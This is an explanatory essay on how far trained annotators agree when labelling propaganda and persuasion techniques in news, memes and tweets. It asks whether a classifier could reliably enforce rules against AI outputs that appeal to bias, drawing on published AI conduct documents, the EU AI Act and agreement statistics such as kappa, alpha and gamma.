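# Annotator disagreement on persuasion and propaganda techniques, and whether a classifier can enforce a ban on appeals to bias

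## What would a classifier for appeals to bias have to check?

An appeal to bias tries to move a reader by triggering a prejudice or a cognitive bias instead of giving relevant reasons. A salesman makes such an appeal when he urges people to buy a pension because all their neighbours have one, and so does a politician who discredits a tax by tying it to a group the audience already dislikes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such text cheaply for millions of readers, and their developers have published rules against manipulation. One way to enforce such a rule is to forbid certain forms of influence in the model's text and run a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on each output before anyone reads it.

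Developers usually build a classifier for appeals to bias from texts that people have labelled by hand, and they measure its accuracy on other hand-labelled texts. The people who label the texts, called annotators, follow a guideline made up of written definitions, examples and exceptions. Since the late 2010s, researchers have had annotators label persuasion techniques, such as appeal to fear or loaded language, in news articles, memes and tweets. Trained annotators often disagree about these labels. If two careful people using the same guideline cannot agree on whether a paragraph appeals to prejudice, it is unclear what it would mean for a classifier to label that paragraph correctly. A developer's promise that its system never makes such appeals is equally unclear.

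### Rules about text and rules about effects

"Do not appeal to bias" is an output-level rule, meaning it restricts what a text may contain. The main alternative is a rule about effects on people, such as one that forbids a system from leading anyone into a decision by impairing their judgement. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether to buy a burglar alarm and be told that burglaries nearby have doubled and that families like theirs are usually next. A checker can apply the output-level rule by comparing this reply with a definition. Applying the rule about effects requires finding out whether the person believed the reply, whether it led them to buy an alarm they would not otherwise have bought and, if the rule mentions harm, whether the purchase left them worse off.

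It is hard to establish what the customer would have done anyway, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the reply. Researchers instead assign some people at random to the frightening reply and others to a neutral one, then compare what the two groups believe or buy. This gives an average effect for the group, which can't show whether the reply manipulated this particular customer, and it is available only after people have read the text. A classifier for effects would have to predict a reader's response in advance, and the developer may know very little about that reader, including facts that could affect the response, such as a break-in last month or a job as a locksmith.

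An output-level check seems to need none of this, because its only input is the text. A developer can run it before the text goes out, an outside auditor can repeat it on the same words, and both sides of a disputed decision can read the text that was judged. These are big practical advantages for a developer with a very large number of outputs a day.

An output-level rule is only a proxy for whether a system manipulates people. A text full of crude appeals to fear may persuade nobody. A list of true facts, picked so that the reader draws a false conclusion, may contain no recognised technique, and a long conversation can wear down someone's resistance through messages that each look innocent. A low count of flagged outputs is direct evidence only of how often a system uses manipulative tactics, not of how often they work. Anyone who prefers the output-level rule accepts some misses and false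 alarms in exchange for something checkable. Annotator agreement matters so much here because if people cannot agree on what a text contains, the rule is no longer checkable but still has the drawbacks of a proxy.

### What existing rules forbid

On 22 January 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published its current constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. In the part on honesty, Anthropic rules out "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". That is very nearly a ban on appeals to bias, but the same passage allows Claude to appeal to emotions or self-interest where the appeal is "accurate and relevant". The reply about burglaries would be legitimate if burglaries really had doubled and such families faced a higher risk. A checker therefore needs the local crime figures to judge accuracy and the customer's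 question to judge relevance, and neither is in the reply.

Other conditions in the constitution also depend on facts outside the text being classified. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing someone through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", which happens in the reader's mind. Its rules for operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, list false urgency, exploited emotions and threats as examples of psychological manipulation against users' interests. Whether urgency is false depends on facts such as whether an offer really ends tonight, and whether the manipulation is against a user's interests depends on the user.

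Anthropic also applies Claude's honesty norms only to sincere assertions. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude may write one without breaking those norms, because both sides know that the essay does not express Claude's own view. The same paragraph can therefore violate the rule if Claude volunteers it but comply if a user requested it. (Separate principles about harm govern whether Claude should help with the request.) A classifier given only the output cannot distinguish these cases. It would need at least the preceding conversation, which is easier to supply than facts about the world and the user.

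OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, which is one reason to want an independent check on outputs. An earlier version, copied on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, includes among its red-line principles a commitment not to allow use of the models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. This rule covers how the models are used. A leaflet that plays on fear of immigrants could have the same wording whether it is a history teacher's classroom example or one of ten thousand variants tailored to individual voters. To detect targeting or scale, a developer would have to look across many outputs and at the account behind them.

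On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of the Spec, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the versions and reports that the red-line principles are unchanged. One of the five values is to facilitate human agency. In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, without treating its own prediction as the user's decision. This standard, too, concerns the person more than the wording. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the Claude constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Although it is a rule of action, OpenAI's red line on manipulation is no easier to check than Anthropic's description, because it describes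 a kind of use, whereas Anthropic describes a kind of technique, which an annotator can at least look for in a text.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act depends much more on effects. It prohibits AI systems that deploy subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A neighbouring clause on exploiting vulnerabilities of age, disability or social and economic situation also requires significant harm. A text classifier could supply evidence about the technique, but the other conditions concern people's behaviour, what they would otherwise have decided, and harm. Its results therefore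 cannot establish either a breach of Article 5 or compliance with it.

*SpecEval* (2025) checked outputs against rules of this type. It prompted a language model to act as a judge and decide whether responses from 16 models by six developers followed statements in the developers' own documents. In its main measure, a provider's model both writes the responses and judges them. On that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's Spec, with lower scores on some key statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. The scores also measure whether a provider's document, model and judge are consistent with one another, so even a perfect score doesn't show that people would label the responses the same way.

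### The nearest labels in existing corpora

No major corpus (collection of labelled texts) of propaganda or persuasion techniques has a label called "appeal to bias". *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) uses 23 techniques. It also gives the counts for earlier corpora and shared tasks, which are competitions where research teams test their systems on the same data. A news corpus and the shared task built on it in 2019 used 18 techniques, a 2020 task on news used 14, a 2021 task on memes used 22, and a 2022 task on Arabic tweets used 20. The *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, written for a competition on Slavic languages, adds false equivalence and appeal to pity to the 23, for a total of 25.

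To train a classifier for appeals to bias on existing data, a developer would have to build the category from related ones. The table below lists the six obvious candidates. The middle column summarises their definitions in the Slavic taxonomy, and the right-hand column compares each with the definition of an appeal to bias.

| Technique | What annotators mark | Where it parts from an appeal to bias |
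|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Promoting or rejecting an idea through the audience's fear or repulsion, for instance by exploiting preconceived judgements | The fear may be well founded and relevant to the decision |
| Appeal to popularity | Justifying an idea on the ground that "everybody" agrees with it or that nobody disagrees | What most people do is sometimes real evidence |
| Appeal to authority | Resting a claim on the weight of a supposed authority | The label covers valid experts as well as invalid ones |
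| Appeal to time | Arguing that the time for an action has come | The deadline may be real |
| Flag-waving | Justifying an idea by the pride of a group or the benefit to it | A benefit to the group can be a relevant reason |
| Loaded language | Using words with strong emotional implications to make an argument seem valid | A strong word can also be the accurate one |

The mismatch is clearest for appeals to authority. Under the taxonomy, citing a valid authority is not a fallacy, but annotators still mark it if the tone of the text capitalises on the authority's weight. A chatbot that tells a patient to take a vaccine because the national health agency recommends it could well get this label, though few people would call that an appeal to bias. The taxonomy's example of an appeal to time is a passage from Martin Luther King's 1963 speech at the March on Washington, in which he insists that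 now is the time to make good on the promises of democracy. Annotators following these definitions record the form that persuasion takes, and most of the labels don't require them to judge whether it is illegitimate. A classifier that reproduced all six labels without error would therefore still flag much legitimate argument.

It would also miss some appeals to bias, because the definition covers cognitive biases as well as prejudices, while the inventories come from the study of propaganda and fallacies. The 25 techniques don't include anchoring, where a writer mentions a very high price first so that a high one looks modest, or appeals to sunk costs, which urge people to continue with a bad project because they have already paid for it. The appeals to popularity, authority and time partly overlap with tendencies that psychologists study under headings such as conformity and scarcity. To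 cover what the techniques leave out, a developer would have to write new definitions and collect new labels.

Annotators need a model of the reader even when an output-level rule gives the classifier none, because several of the definitions mention the audience. Annotators mark flag-waving on the understanding that it usually presumes an audience with certain "beliefs, biases, and prejudices", and they mark an appeal to values when a writer links an idea to values that the target audience regards as positive. To apply such a definition, an annotator has to imagine an audience, and two annotators may imagine different ones.

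The boundaries between techniques matter more under some rules than others. The taxonomy allows several labels on one passage, so a frightening description of the status quo may count as an appeal to fear and also contain loaded language. If a developer bans all six techniques, an annotator who marks fear and another who marks only loaded language both report a violation, and their disagreement doesn't change the outcome. But if the developer bans appeals to fear and permits loaded language, the same two annotators disagree about whether the output is allowed.

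### How a label is made

Piskorski and colleagues designed their annotation campaign to get the highest quality they could and described it in detail, so it is a good example to go through step by step. It covered about 1,000 documents in six languages and involved more than 30 people.

Annotators first read the guideline and labelled a trial article in English that contained three examples of each technique. They discussed their errors and difficulties with the organisers, then moved on to real articles in their own language. An experienced speaker of that language met them at the first article to resolve doubts. Two annotators labelled each document, and the pairs changed where a language had more than two annotators. For persuasion techniques, they marked spans of text and labelled each span with a technique.

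Every week the organisers sent each annotator a report comparing their marks with others' on the same documents, computed the agreement between every pair of annotators, and held a meeting about hard cases. Once two annotators had finished a document, a more experienced annotator, the curator, went through the conflicts with them and merged their work into one version. This step is consolidation, and it produces the gold labels, which Piskorski and colleagues call ground truth. Curators then checked the most difficult techniques a second time. They also sorted all marked passages alphabetically to see whether near-identical wording had received different labels, and met with curators for other languages to keep their practice consistent.

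In the last step, a developer trains the classifier on one part of the gold-labelled texts to reproduce the labels from the words, then tests it on another part. A language-model judge can skip the training because it follows a written rule in its prompt, but the developer still needs gold labels to check its verdicts.

Consolidating the annotations makes the data usable but removes information about where annotators disagreed. A passage that both annotators marked immediately gets the same label as one they argued over for ten minutes. Neither a classifier trained on the consolidated labels nor a score computed from them distinguishes the two. Agreement figures are calculated from the separate annotations before they are merged, and are usually the only evidence of disagreement available to readers of the final corpus.

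Two features of this procedure affect how to read those figures. First, annotators compare notes every week. O'Connor (2025), in *Annotations and tasks*, a university lecture on language processing, describes the general cycle: write a guideline, annotate a little, discuss the disagreements, revise the guideline and start again. This is good practice and probably raises agreement, but some of that agreement may come from understandings reached in meetings, which a new team or a language-model judge with only the written guideline would not share. Second, Piskorski and colleagues used agreement scores to identify curators, on the stated assumption that people who agree more with their colleagues are better suited to the role. That is reasonable when the outliers are careless, but when a definition has two defensible readings, it will tend to favour the more common one.

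### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. For example, two annotators, A and B, might each check the same 1,000 chatbot answers for appeals to bias. Each flags 100 answers, including 40 that they both flag.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A does not flag | 60 | 840 | 900 |
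| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A and B both flag 40 of the 1,000 answers and neither flags 840, so their raw agreement is 88%. But B flags only 40 of the 100 answers that A flags, and they agree on only a quarter of the 160 answers that at least one of them flags.

Raw agreement hides this because most answers are unobjectionable, and it counts every answer that both annotators left unflagged. An annotator who read none of the answers and flagged nothing would agree with A on 900 of them, or 90%, which is more than B did. A classifier that never flags anything is likewise 90% accurate when A's labels are the standard. The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. If A and B each flagged 10 answers out of 1,000 and shared 4 of them, they would still confirm only 40% of each other's flags, but raw agreement would be 98.8%.

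Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Its formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if both annotators handed out their labels at random, each keeping to their usual frequencies. The denominator is the room that exists between chance and perfect agreement. As O'Connor explains it, kappa measures how far up that room the annotators got, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It falls below 0 if they agree less often than chance would have it.

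In the example, each annotator flags 10% of answers. By chance, both would flag the same answer with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This gives $p_e$ = 0.82, so chance alone would produce most of the observed 88% agreement. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33.

Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, uses each person's own label frequencies, as in the calculation above. The version in O'Connor's lecture pools both annotators' labels first, and Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled approach to larger groups. Both approaches give the same result in the example because A and B flag equally often, but the results differ when one annotator is much stricter than the other.

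Kappa, however, depends on how common the label is. Suppose A and B each flagged 500 of the 1,000 answers and shared 440. Raw agreement would again be 88%, but chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.76 instead of 0.33. A kappa from one collection of texts therefore does not apply to another where violations are more or less common. This matters for a ban on appeals to bias because Piskorski and colleagues deliberately chose sources that would give them mostly polarised articles rich in persuasion techniques, while ordinary chatbot answers about recipes and spreadsheets are likely to contain far fewer. For enforcement, it helps to report both kappa and the share of one annotator's flags that the other confirms.

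Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, as 1 − $D_o$/$D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between annotators and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all their labels were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped items, which is convenient in annotation campaigns where the pairs change. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, so that on a five-point scale of manipulativeness, a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 4 against a 5. For A and B, with a yes-or-no label and no skipped items, alpha is 0.33, the same as kappa to two decimals.

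Neither measure suits spans very well. The taxonomy's example of loaded language is a complaint that someone keeps "feeding these people with trash". One annotator might mark only "trash", another might mark the whole phrase, and a third might mark the whole phrase but label it exaggeration. Kappa needs a fixed list of items on which annotators either agree or disagree, but here the annotators choose the items.

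Gamma, which Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced in 2015, deals with this in two stages. It first pairs up the annotators' spans in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a pair grows with the distance between the two spans' positions and the difference between their labels, and each unpaired span adds a fixed penalty. Gamma then divides this total by the average total for randomised versions of the annotations, and subtracts the result from 1 to get the score. The annotator who marked one word and the annotator who marked the phrase get partial credit, whereas a strict comparison of boundaries would give them none. Researchers have to choose how heavily to weigh position against label, so two gamma scores are comparable only if they were calculated with the same settings.

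The right unit of annotation depends on what the classifier is for. If it only blocks or releases whole answers, two annotators who mark different sentences in the same answer still agree that it should be blocked. If a developer wants the system to delete or rewrite the offending words, or to show a user what was wrong, annotators must agree on spans, which is harder.

Researchers judge these scores against conventional thresholds. The usual ones for alpha come from Klaus Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of media texts. He recommended relying on variables that score at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. He and his co-authors first adopted these thresholds as a working policy in a 1969 study of violence on television, and computational linguists took them up in the 1990s. Krippendorff said the choice of threshold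 should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

Researchers commonly interpret kappa using a scale from a 1977 article by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They illustrated the scale with neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis and described its divisions as "clearly arbitrary". A and B, at 0.33, have fair agreement on this scale, but their labels would be unfit even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

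If two annotators each flag 100 of 1,000 answers, they must flag 70 of the same answers to reach the kappa threshold of 0.667, and 82 to reach the threshold of 0.8. So even at 0.8, the level Krippendorff considered reliable, one annotator would let through 18 of every 100 answers that the other would block.

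## How far do trained annotators agree on propaganda techniques?

Published agreement figures for propaganda techniques range from 0.24 to 0.91, on measures where 1 means perfect agreement. The lowest come from comparing annotators who worked separately. Most of the highest come from comparing an annotator's labels with gold labels that the same annotator helped produce, which is a much easier test.

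### The first large news corpus

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the scheme of 18 techniques that most later schemes build on. Its dataset contains 451 articles from 48 news outlets. More than 80% of the articles came from outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic.

They rejected crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online for small amounts of labelling, because workers would need too long to understand and memorise 18 definitions, and because the average annotator in preliminary experiments failed to separate personal opinions from the judgement. People who shared the views in a clearly propagandistic text were unlikely to call it propaganda. If this holds generally, it is a problem for a ban on appeals to bias, because the readers most open to an appeal would be the least likely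 to flag it.

The researchers instead hired a professional annotation company. In a trial, four of its annotators labelled six articles separately. Their agreement, measured with gamma, a measure for spans, was 0.34 on the position of the spans alone and 0.31 on position and technique together. Da San Martino and colleagues considered these values low even for gamma, which tends to give low values, and added a second stage to the procedure. Two teams, each with two annotators and a consolidator, annotated about 220 articles apiece. The annotators first worked separately, then met the consolidator to discuss every instance and agree on a final version. The whole corpus took 395 hours of work.

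In the separate stage, agreement was no better than in the trial. The two teams scored 0.30 and 0.34 for spans alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 with techniques included. Including the techniques made so little difference that Da San Martino and colleagues concluded annotators seldom gave different names to the same passage. Usually one annotator had marked a passage that the other had missed.

Annotators made 11,122 marks that their partner did not make. The gold labels include 5,921 of these (53%), and the teams dropped the other 5,201 after discussion. By the corpus's own standard, then, the partner missed a technique in just over half of these cases and was right to leave the passage unmarked in the rest. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a passage contained a technique at all, and a classifier that blocks or releases text must also decide this.

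The finished corpus has 7,485 labelled instances. If each surviving mark became one instance, nearly four in five gold labels were initially marked by only one of two professional annotators.

### Why agreement with the gold label runs higher

Da San Martino and colleagues also calculated gamma between each annotator and the gold label. For spans, it was 0.58 and 0.74 in the first team, and 0.76 and 0.42 in the second. On average, these values are about twice the agreement between the annotators.

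A calculation shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, annotators A and B each flagged 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers and shared 40 of those flags, which gave a kappa of 0.33. Suppose they then meet a consolidator, who accepts the 40 shared flags and half of the 60 that each made alone. The gold label then contains 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 flags, and each annotator made 70 of them. Each annotator has 94% raw agreement with the gold label and a kappa of (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. That is twice the kappa between the two annotators, although neither has changed any flags.

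If the consolidator had settled every disputed flag by coin toss, the annotators' kappa with the gold label would still average about 0.67. Kappa rises because the gold label is built from the annotators' own marks, so the rise is not evidence that the disputed cases were settled correctly.

Agreement with the gold label does say something about agreement between annotators, because two people can't both be close to the same labels and far from each other. If A, B and the gold label G all flag equally often, then

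$$\kappa_{AB} \geq \kappa_{AG} + \kappa_{BG} - 1$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.67 + 0.67 − 1, or 0.33 when calculated from the unrounded values, which is exactly the agreement between A and B. So two annotators can each reach 0.667 agreement with the gold label, Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions, while agreeing with each other only half as much.

Real consolidators presumably do better than a coin flip, but they agree with some annotators more than others. In the second team of the 2019 campaign, one annotator had a gamma of 0.76 with the gold labels and the other had 0.42. The first may have read more carefully, argued more persuasively in the meetings, or happened to share the consolidator's reading of the definitions, and gamma cannot distinguish between these explanations.

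### The meme corpus

*Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) presents 950 memes labelled with 22 techniques, two of which apply only to images. Three annotators labelled each meme separately, then met with three consolidators, and all six discussed every meme, including those on which nobody disagreed. They did this once for the text and again for the text and image together. They discarded five memes on which they could not reach a clear conclusion.

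Krippendorff's alpha between each annotator and the final label was 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56, an average of 0.77. Dimitrov and colleagues call this inter-annotator agreement and cite it as a reason for confidence in the labels, but it doesn't directly measure agreement between annotators. If we apply the inequality above roughly, that agreement would be at least 0.74 between the first and second annotators, 0.39 between the first and third, and 0.47 between the second and third. Those would be respectable figures for a task with 22 techniques if the annotators had worked independently.

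At the start of the second round, the organisers deliberately showed annotators the consolidated text labels from the first, so that they would concentrate on what the image added. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021) count 1,642 technique labels for the text alone and 2,488 for the whole memes in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, their overview of the shared task that used the same memes. Annotators may therefore have already seen up to two-thirds of the final labels in consolidated form. The alphas combine each annotator's labels from both rounds, so some of the agreement may come from annotators leaving those labels in place.

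### News in six languages

The largest campaign, the six-language one described in the previous section, produced the data for a 2023 shared task in SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. In *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation*, Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) analysed how far the campaign's annotators agreed. By their count, about 40 annotators labelled some 1,600 articles with 23 techniques and marked about 37,000 spans. (The total includes the English articles, which the organisers took from the 2019 work and partly relabelled.) Most annotators were media analysts or linguists, around 80% had annotated similar texts before, and all had a 60-page guideline.

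Before consolidation, alpha was 0.342, about half of Krippendorff's lower threshold and close to the kappa of A and B. Agreement was this low even though the annotators had trained together and received weekly reports on their conflicting annotations. The organisers also used the agreement scores to remove low performers during the campaign.

Stronger annotators agreed with one another more, but their agreement was still low. When the organisers split the annotators into two groups, alpha was 0.415 among the stronger and 0.250 among the weaker. Their two publications describe the split differently. According to Stefanovitch and Piskorski, curators sorted the annotators by judgement and then confirmed the result numerically. *SemEval-2023 Task 3*, the organisers' overview by Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, describes a division at the median score against the gold labels. On either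 account, the stronger annotators were those whose labels were closer to the curated ones, and labels that are close to the same standard tend to be close to each other. Some of the gap in alpha therefore comes from how the groups were formed.

Two curators who had labelled the same articles before becoming curators reached an agreement of 0.588, which both publications describe as close to the recommended value. Piskorski and colleagues add that the figure comes from Italian, the only language with two curators. It is the campaign's highest agreement between people working separately, and it suggests that a carefully selected pair can come near the level for tentative conclusions. But it rests on one pair in one language, and the organisers had used agreement to choose curators.

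### Short posts and newer corpora

Salman, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text*, report a much higher alpha of 0.76. They studied 1,030 posts that mix English with Urdu in Latin script, using a list of 20 propaganda techniques. The two annotators, both AI researchers with master's degrees, trained together in three stages. They labelled each post separately, compared their labels, questioned each other about the differences and discarded the post if they still disagreed.

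Salman and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated the 0.76 before or after these discussions. If they calculated it afterwards, or only on the posts that were kept, it would be weak evidence of independent agreement. Even a figure based on the annotators' separate labels would measure agreement between two people who had learned the task together, on posts left after the researchers had removed those that needed extensive background knowledge or made no sense without the original thread.

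Agreement can also be high among crowd workers when the task is simpler than identifying techniques or marking spans. In *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had workers on the online platform Prolific label each of 30,000 tweets, mostly about the war in Ukraine, as propaganda or not. Kappa between pairs of workers was 0.71 for this label and 0.62 for the stance of the propaganda, such as opposition to Ukraine or support for the Russian government.

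Maarouf and colleagues also tested the instructions on samples of 100 tweets and revised them three times, until alpha among three workers rose above 0.8. They then discarded and repeated the annotation of any batch in which kappa was 0.4 or lower, or in which a worker got more than a fifth of the control tweets wrong. This affected 7.5% of the batch annotations, so the final kappa partly reflects the rule for keeping batches. The result also does not refute the worry about crowd workers' opinions, because the workers lived in Britain or the United States and were mainly looking for pro-Russian propaganda, and probably few of them sympathised with it.

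*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) combines Arabic and English texts labelled with 23 techniques. Agreement between individual annotators and the consolidated labels, measured by gamma, was 0.546 for Arabic and 0.535 for English. The Arabic figure comes from an earlier study in which three annotators labelled each paragraph and two experts reviewed their work. For English, at least two annotators labelled each article, and one expert resolved the differences.

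*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labels 222 documents for 25 persuasion techniques. The documents are parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish, and Russian posts from the messaging service Telegram. They are part of the data for the *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025). Two annotators labelled each document, and a curator checked the labels against the guideline and corrected them where needed. The 2026 paper's description of this process discusses the techniques that annotators found hardest but gives no agreement figure.

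### The figures together

| Corpus | Texts and labels | Annotators | Agreement | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019 | 451 news articles, 18 techniques | Two teams of two | Gamma 0.30 and 0.34 for spans, 0.24 and 0.28 with techniques | Two annotators, before discussion |
| Same corpus | Same | Same four people | Gamma 0.42 to 0.76 for spans, 0.39 to 0.74 with techniques | One annotator with the gold label |
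| Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021 | 950 memes, 22 techniques | Three per meme | Alpha 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56 | One annotator with the gold label |
| Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023 | About 1,600 news articles in six languages, 23 techniques | About 40, at least two per article | Alpha 0.342 overall, 0.415 for the stronger group, 0.250 for the weaker | Annotators with each other, before consolidation |
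| Same campaign, curators | Italian articles, 23 techniques | Two | Alpha 0.588 | Two annotators, before consolidation |
| Salman and colleagues, 2023 | 1,030 posts in English and Urdu, 20 techniques | Two | Alpha 0.76 | Two annotators, stage not specified |
| Maarouf and colleagues, 2023 | 30,000 tweets, propaganda or not | Two per batch | Kappa 0.71 | Two annotators, after weak batches were redone |
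| Kmainasi and colleagues, 2026 | Arabic news paragraphs, 23 techniques | Three per paragraph | Gamma 0.546 | Individual annotators with the gold label |
| Same corpus, English | 347 news articles, 23 techniques | At least two per article | Gamma 0.535 | Individual annotators with the gold label |

The gamma of 0.34 from 2019 and the alpha of 0.342 from 2023 measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the corpora, and their similarity isn't a replication. To calculate alpha on marked passages, researchers first have to decide what counts as an item, which gamma doesn't require, and that choice can change the result completely.

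Suppose a tweet contains two insults, and one annotator marks only the first as name calling while the other marks only the second. They agree perfectly if the comparison is about which techniques the whole tweet contains, but they disagree on both insults if each is compared separately.

Length also matters, because an annotator has many more chances to overlook something in an article than in a meme. The 2019 articles average 914 words and contain about 17 labelled instances each, whereas the memes average 18 words.

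Values of the same measure may not be comparable either. The alphas of 0.342 and 0.76 come from campaigns that differ in number of languages, number of people and text length, so we can't conclude from the gap that the two Urdu speakers had a better guideline. Comparisons within one campaign are safest, such as the 2019 comparison between annotators and the gold label.

ProBel's gammas fall well inside the range of the 2019 gold-label comparisons, so there is no sign that seven years of work on schemes and guidelines has brought annotators much closer to the gold label. This comparison is tentative because the texts differ and the settings for gamma may differ too.

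### Does consolidation solve the problem?

The organisers of the 2023 campaign argue that agreement before consolidation, which was 0.342, measures how difficult the curators' job was and is a poor guide to the quality of the final labels.

Low agreement can be harmless. Suppose two proofreaders, working independently, each find a random half of the misprints in a book. They will agree poorly, but together they will find about three-quarters of the misprints. Their disagreement does no harm because anyone can recognise a misprint once it has been pointed out. If propaganda techniques are like misprints in this way, merging the annotators' marks is the right remedy.

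Some evidence supports the comparison with proofreading. The meme team settled all but five memes, and Salman and colleagues report that disagreements rarely survived discussion. The 2019 figures fit it less well, since annotators and consolidators rejected almost half of the marks that only one person had made. Proofreaders don't usually mark thousands of correct spellings as misprints. And when people agree in a meeting held to produce one label, it is unclear how each would have labelled the passage alone.

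A better test would be to have two teams annotate and consolidate the same texts separately, then compare their gold labels. The 2019 campaign had two complete teams, each with its own consolidator, but they worked on different articles. For *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a follow-up with 536 articles and 14 techniques, at least three experts who had taken no part in the original annotation revisited the test articles and adjusted the spans and labels. This was a useful second check, but the experts were revising existing labels rather than labelling the articles independently.

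Stefanovitch and Piskorski recognise that ordinary agreement measures do not assess the finished corpus, so they tried to assess it in two other ways. First, they used the two Italian curators' alpha of 0.588 as a rough estimate of the corpus's coherence, assuming that curators would be at least as consistent when curating as when annotating. That assumption is plausible, but the estimate applies one pair's result to curators in other languages who had never labelled the same texts.

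Second, they invented a measure that compares passages from different documents. A language model turns each labelled passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, even in different languages. The measure is the share of pairs of similar passages that have the same label. Among the four most active curators, this share was 0.567 after they had consolidated individual documents and 0.574 after a further check across the corpus. Without loaded language and name calling, which make up nearly half of all annotations, the shares were only 0.323 and 0.346.

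These shares probably understate the consistency of the labels, because the method often pairs unrelated passages. Stefanovitch and Piskorski examined 502 pairs with conflicting labels by hand and found that 237 were unrelated in meaning. Another 142 were close enough that a curator would want to look at them, and 123 were practically identical. Those 123 are real inconsistencies that consolidation should remove, unless the context justifies different labels.

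A more serious problem for enforcing a ban is that the measure leaves out any phrase that one curator labelled and another left unmarked. Such phrases were the main source of disagreement in 2019, and under a ban, whether a phrase is marked determines whether the text is allowed.

The organisers' defence is also more relevant to a developer who trains a classifier on the gold labels, and so benefits from the curators' work, than to an outside auditor who checks the classifier's decisions with only the written guideline. The auditor is in much the same position as an annotator before consolidation, so for news articles the alpha of 0.342 is a better guide to the agreement the auditor can expect than any comparison with a gold label.

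## Which techniques divide annotators, and why?

Annotators can disagree about whether a passage contains a technique, where the technique starts and ends, and what to call it. Suppose a leaflet warns, "Decent families are already leaving this street, so sell before the newcomers arrive." One annotator marks the whole sentence as an appeal to fear or prejudice. Another marks only the last five words and calls them an appeal to time. A third reads the sentence as ordinary advice about house prices and marks nothing.

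An overall agreement score combines these disagreements, but only the third annotator would release the leaflet if every technique were banned. In most studies that separate the three kinds of disagreement, annotators disagree most often about whether to mark a passage at all.

### What to call a passage

In the 2023 campaign on news in six languages, where overall alpha was 0.342, Stefanovitch and Piskorski measured disagreement over technique names separately. They included only cases where two annotators had marked nearly the same words, with lengths differing by no more than 10%. For each technique, they calculated how often one annotator used its name and the other chose a different one. This rate runs from 0, when the two always chose the same name, to 1, when they never did.

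The table shows 12 of the 23 techniques, including the six closest to an appeal to bias. The stronger half consists of the annotators with the highest average kappa.

| Technique | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Name calling | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.315 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.158 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.222 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
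| Appeal to popularity | 0.231 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Flag-waving | 0.286 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Appeal to time | 0.333 | 0.750 | 0.333 |
| False dilemma | 0.400 | 0.154 | 1.00 |
| Doubt | 0.426 | 0.286 | 0.456 |
| Repetition | 0.444 | 0.667 | 0.400 |
| Whataboutism | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Red herring | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.00 |

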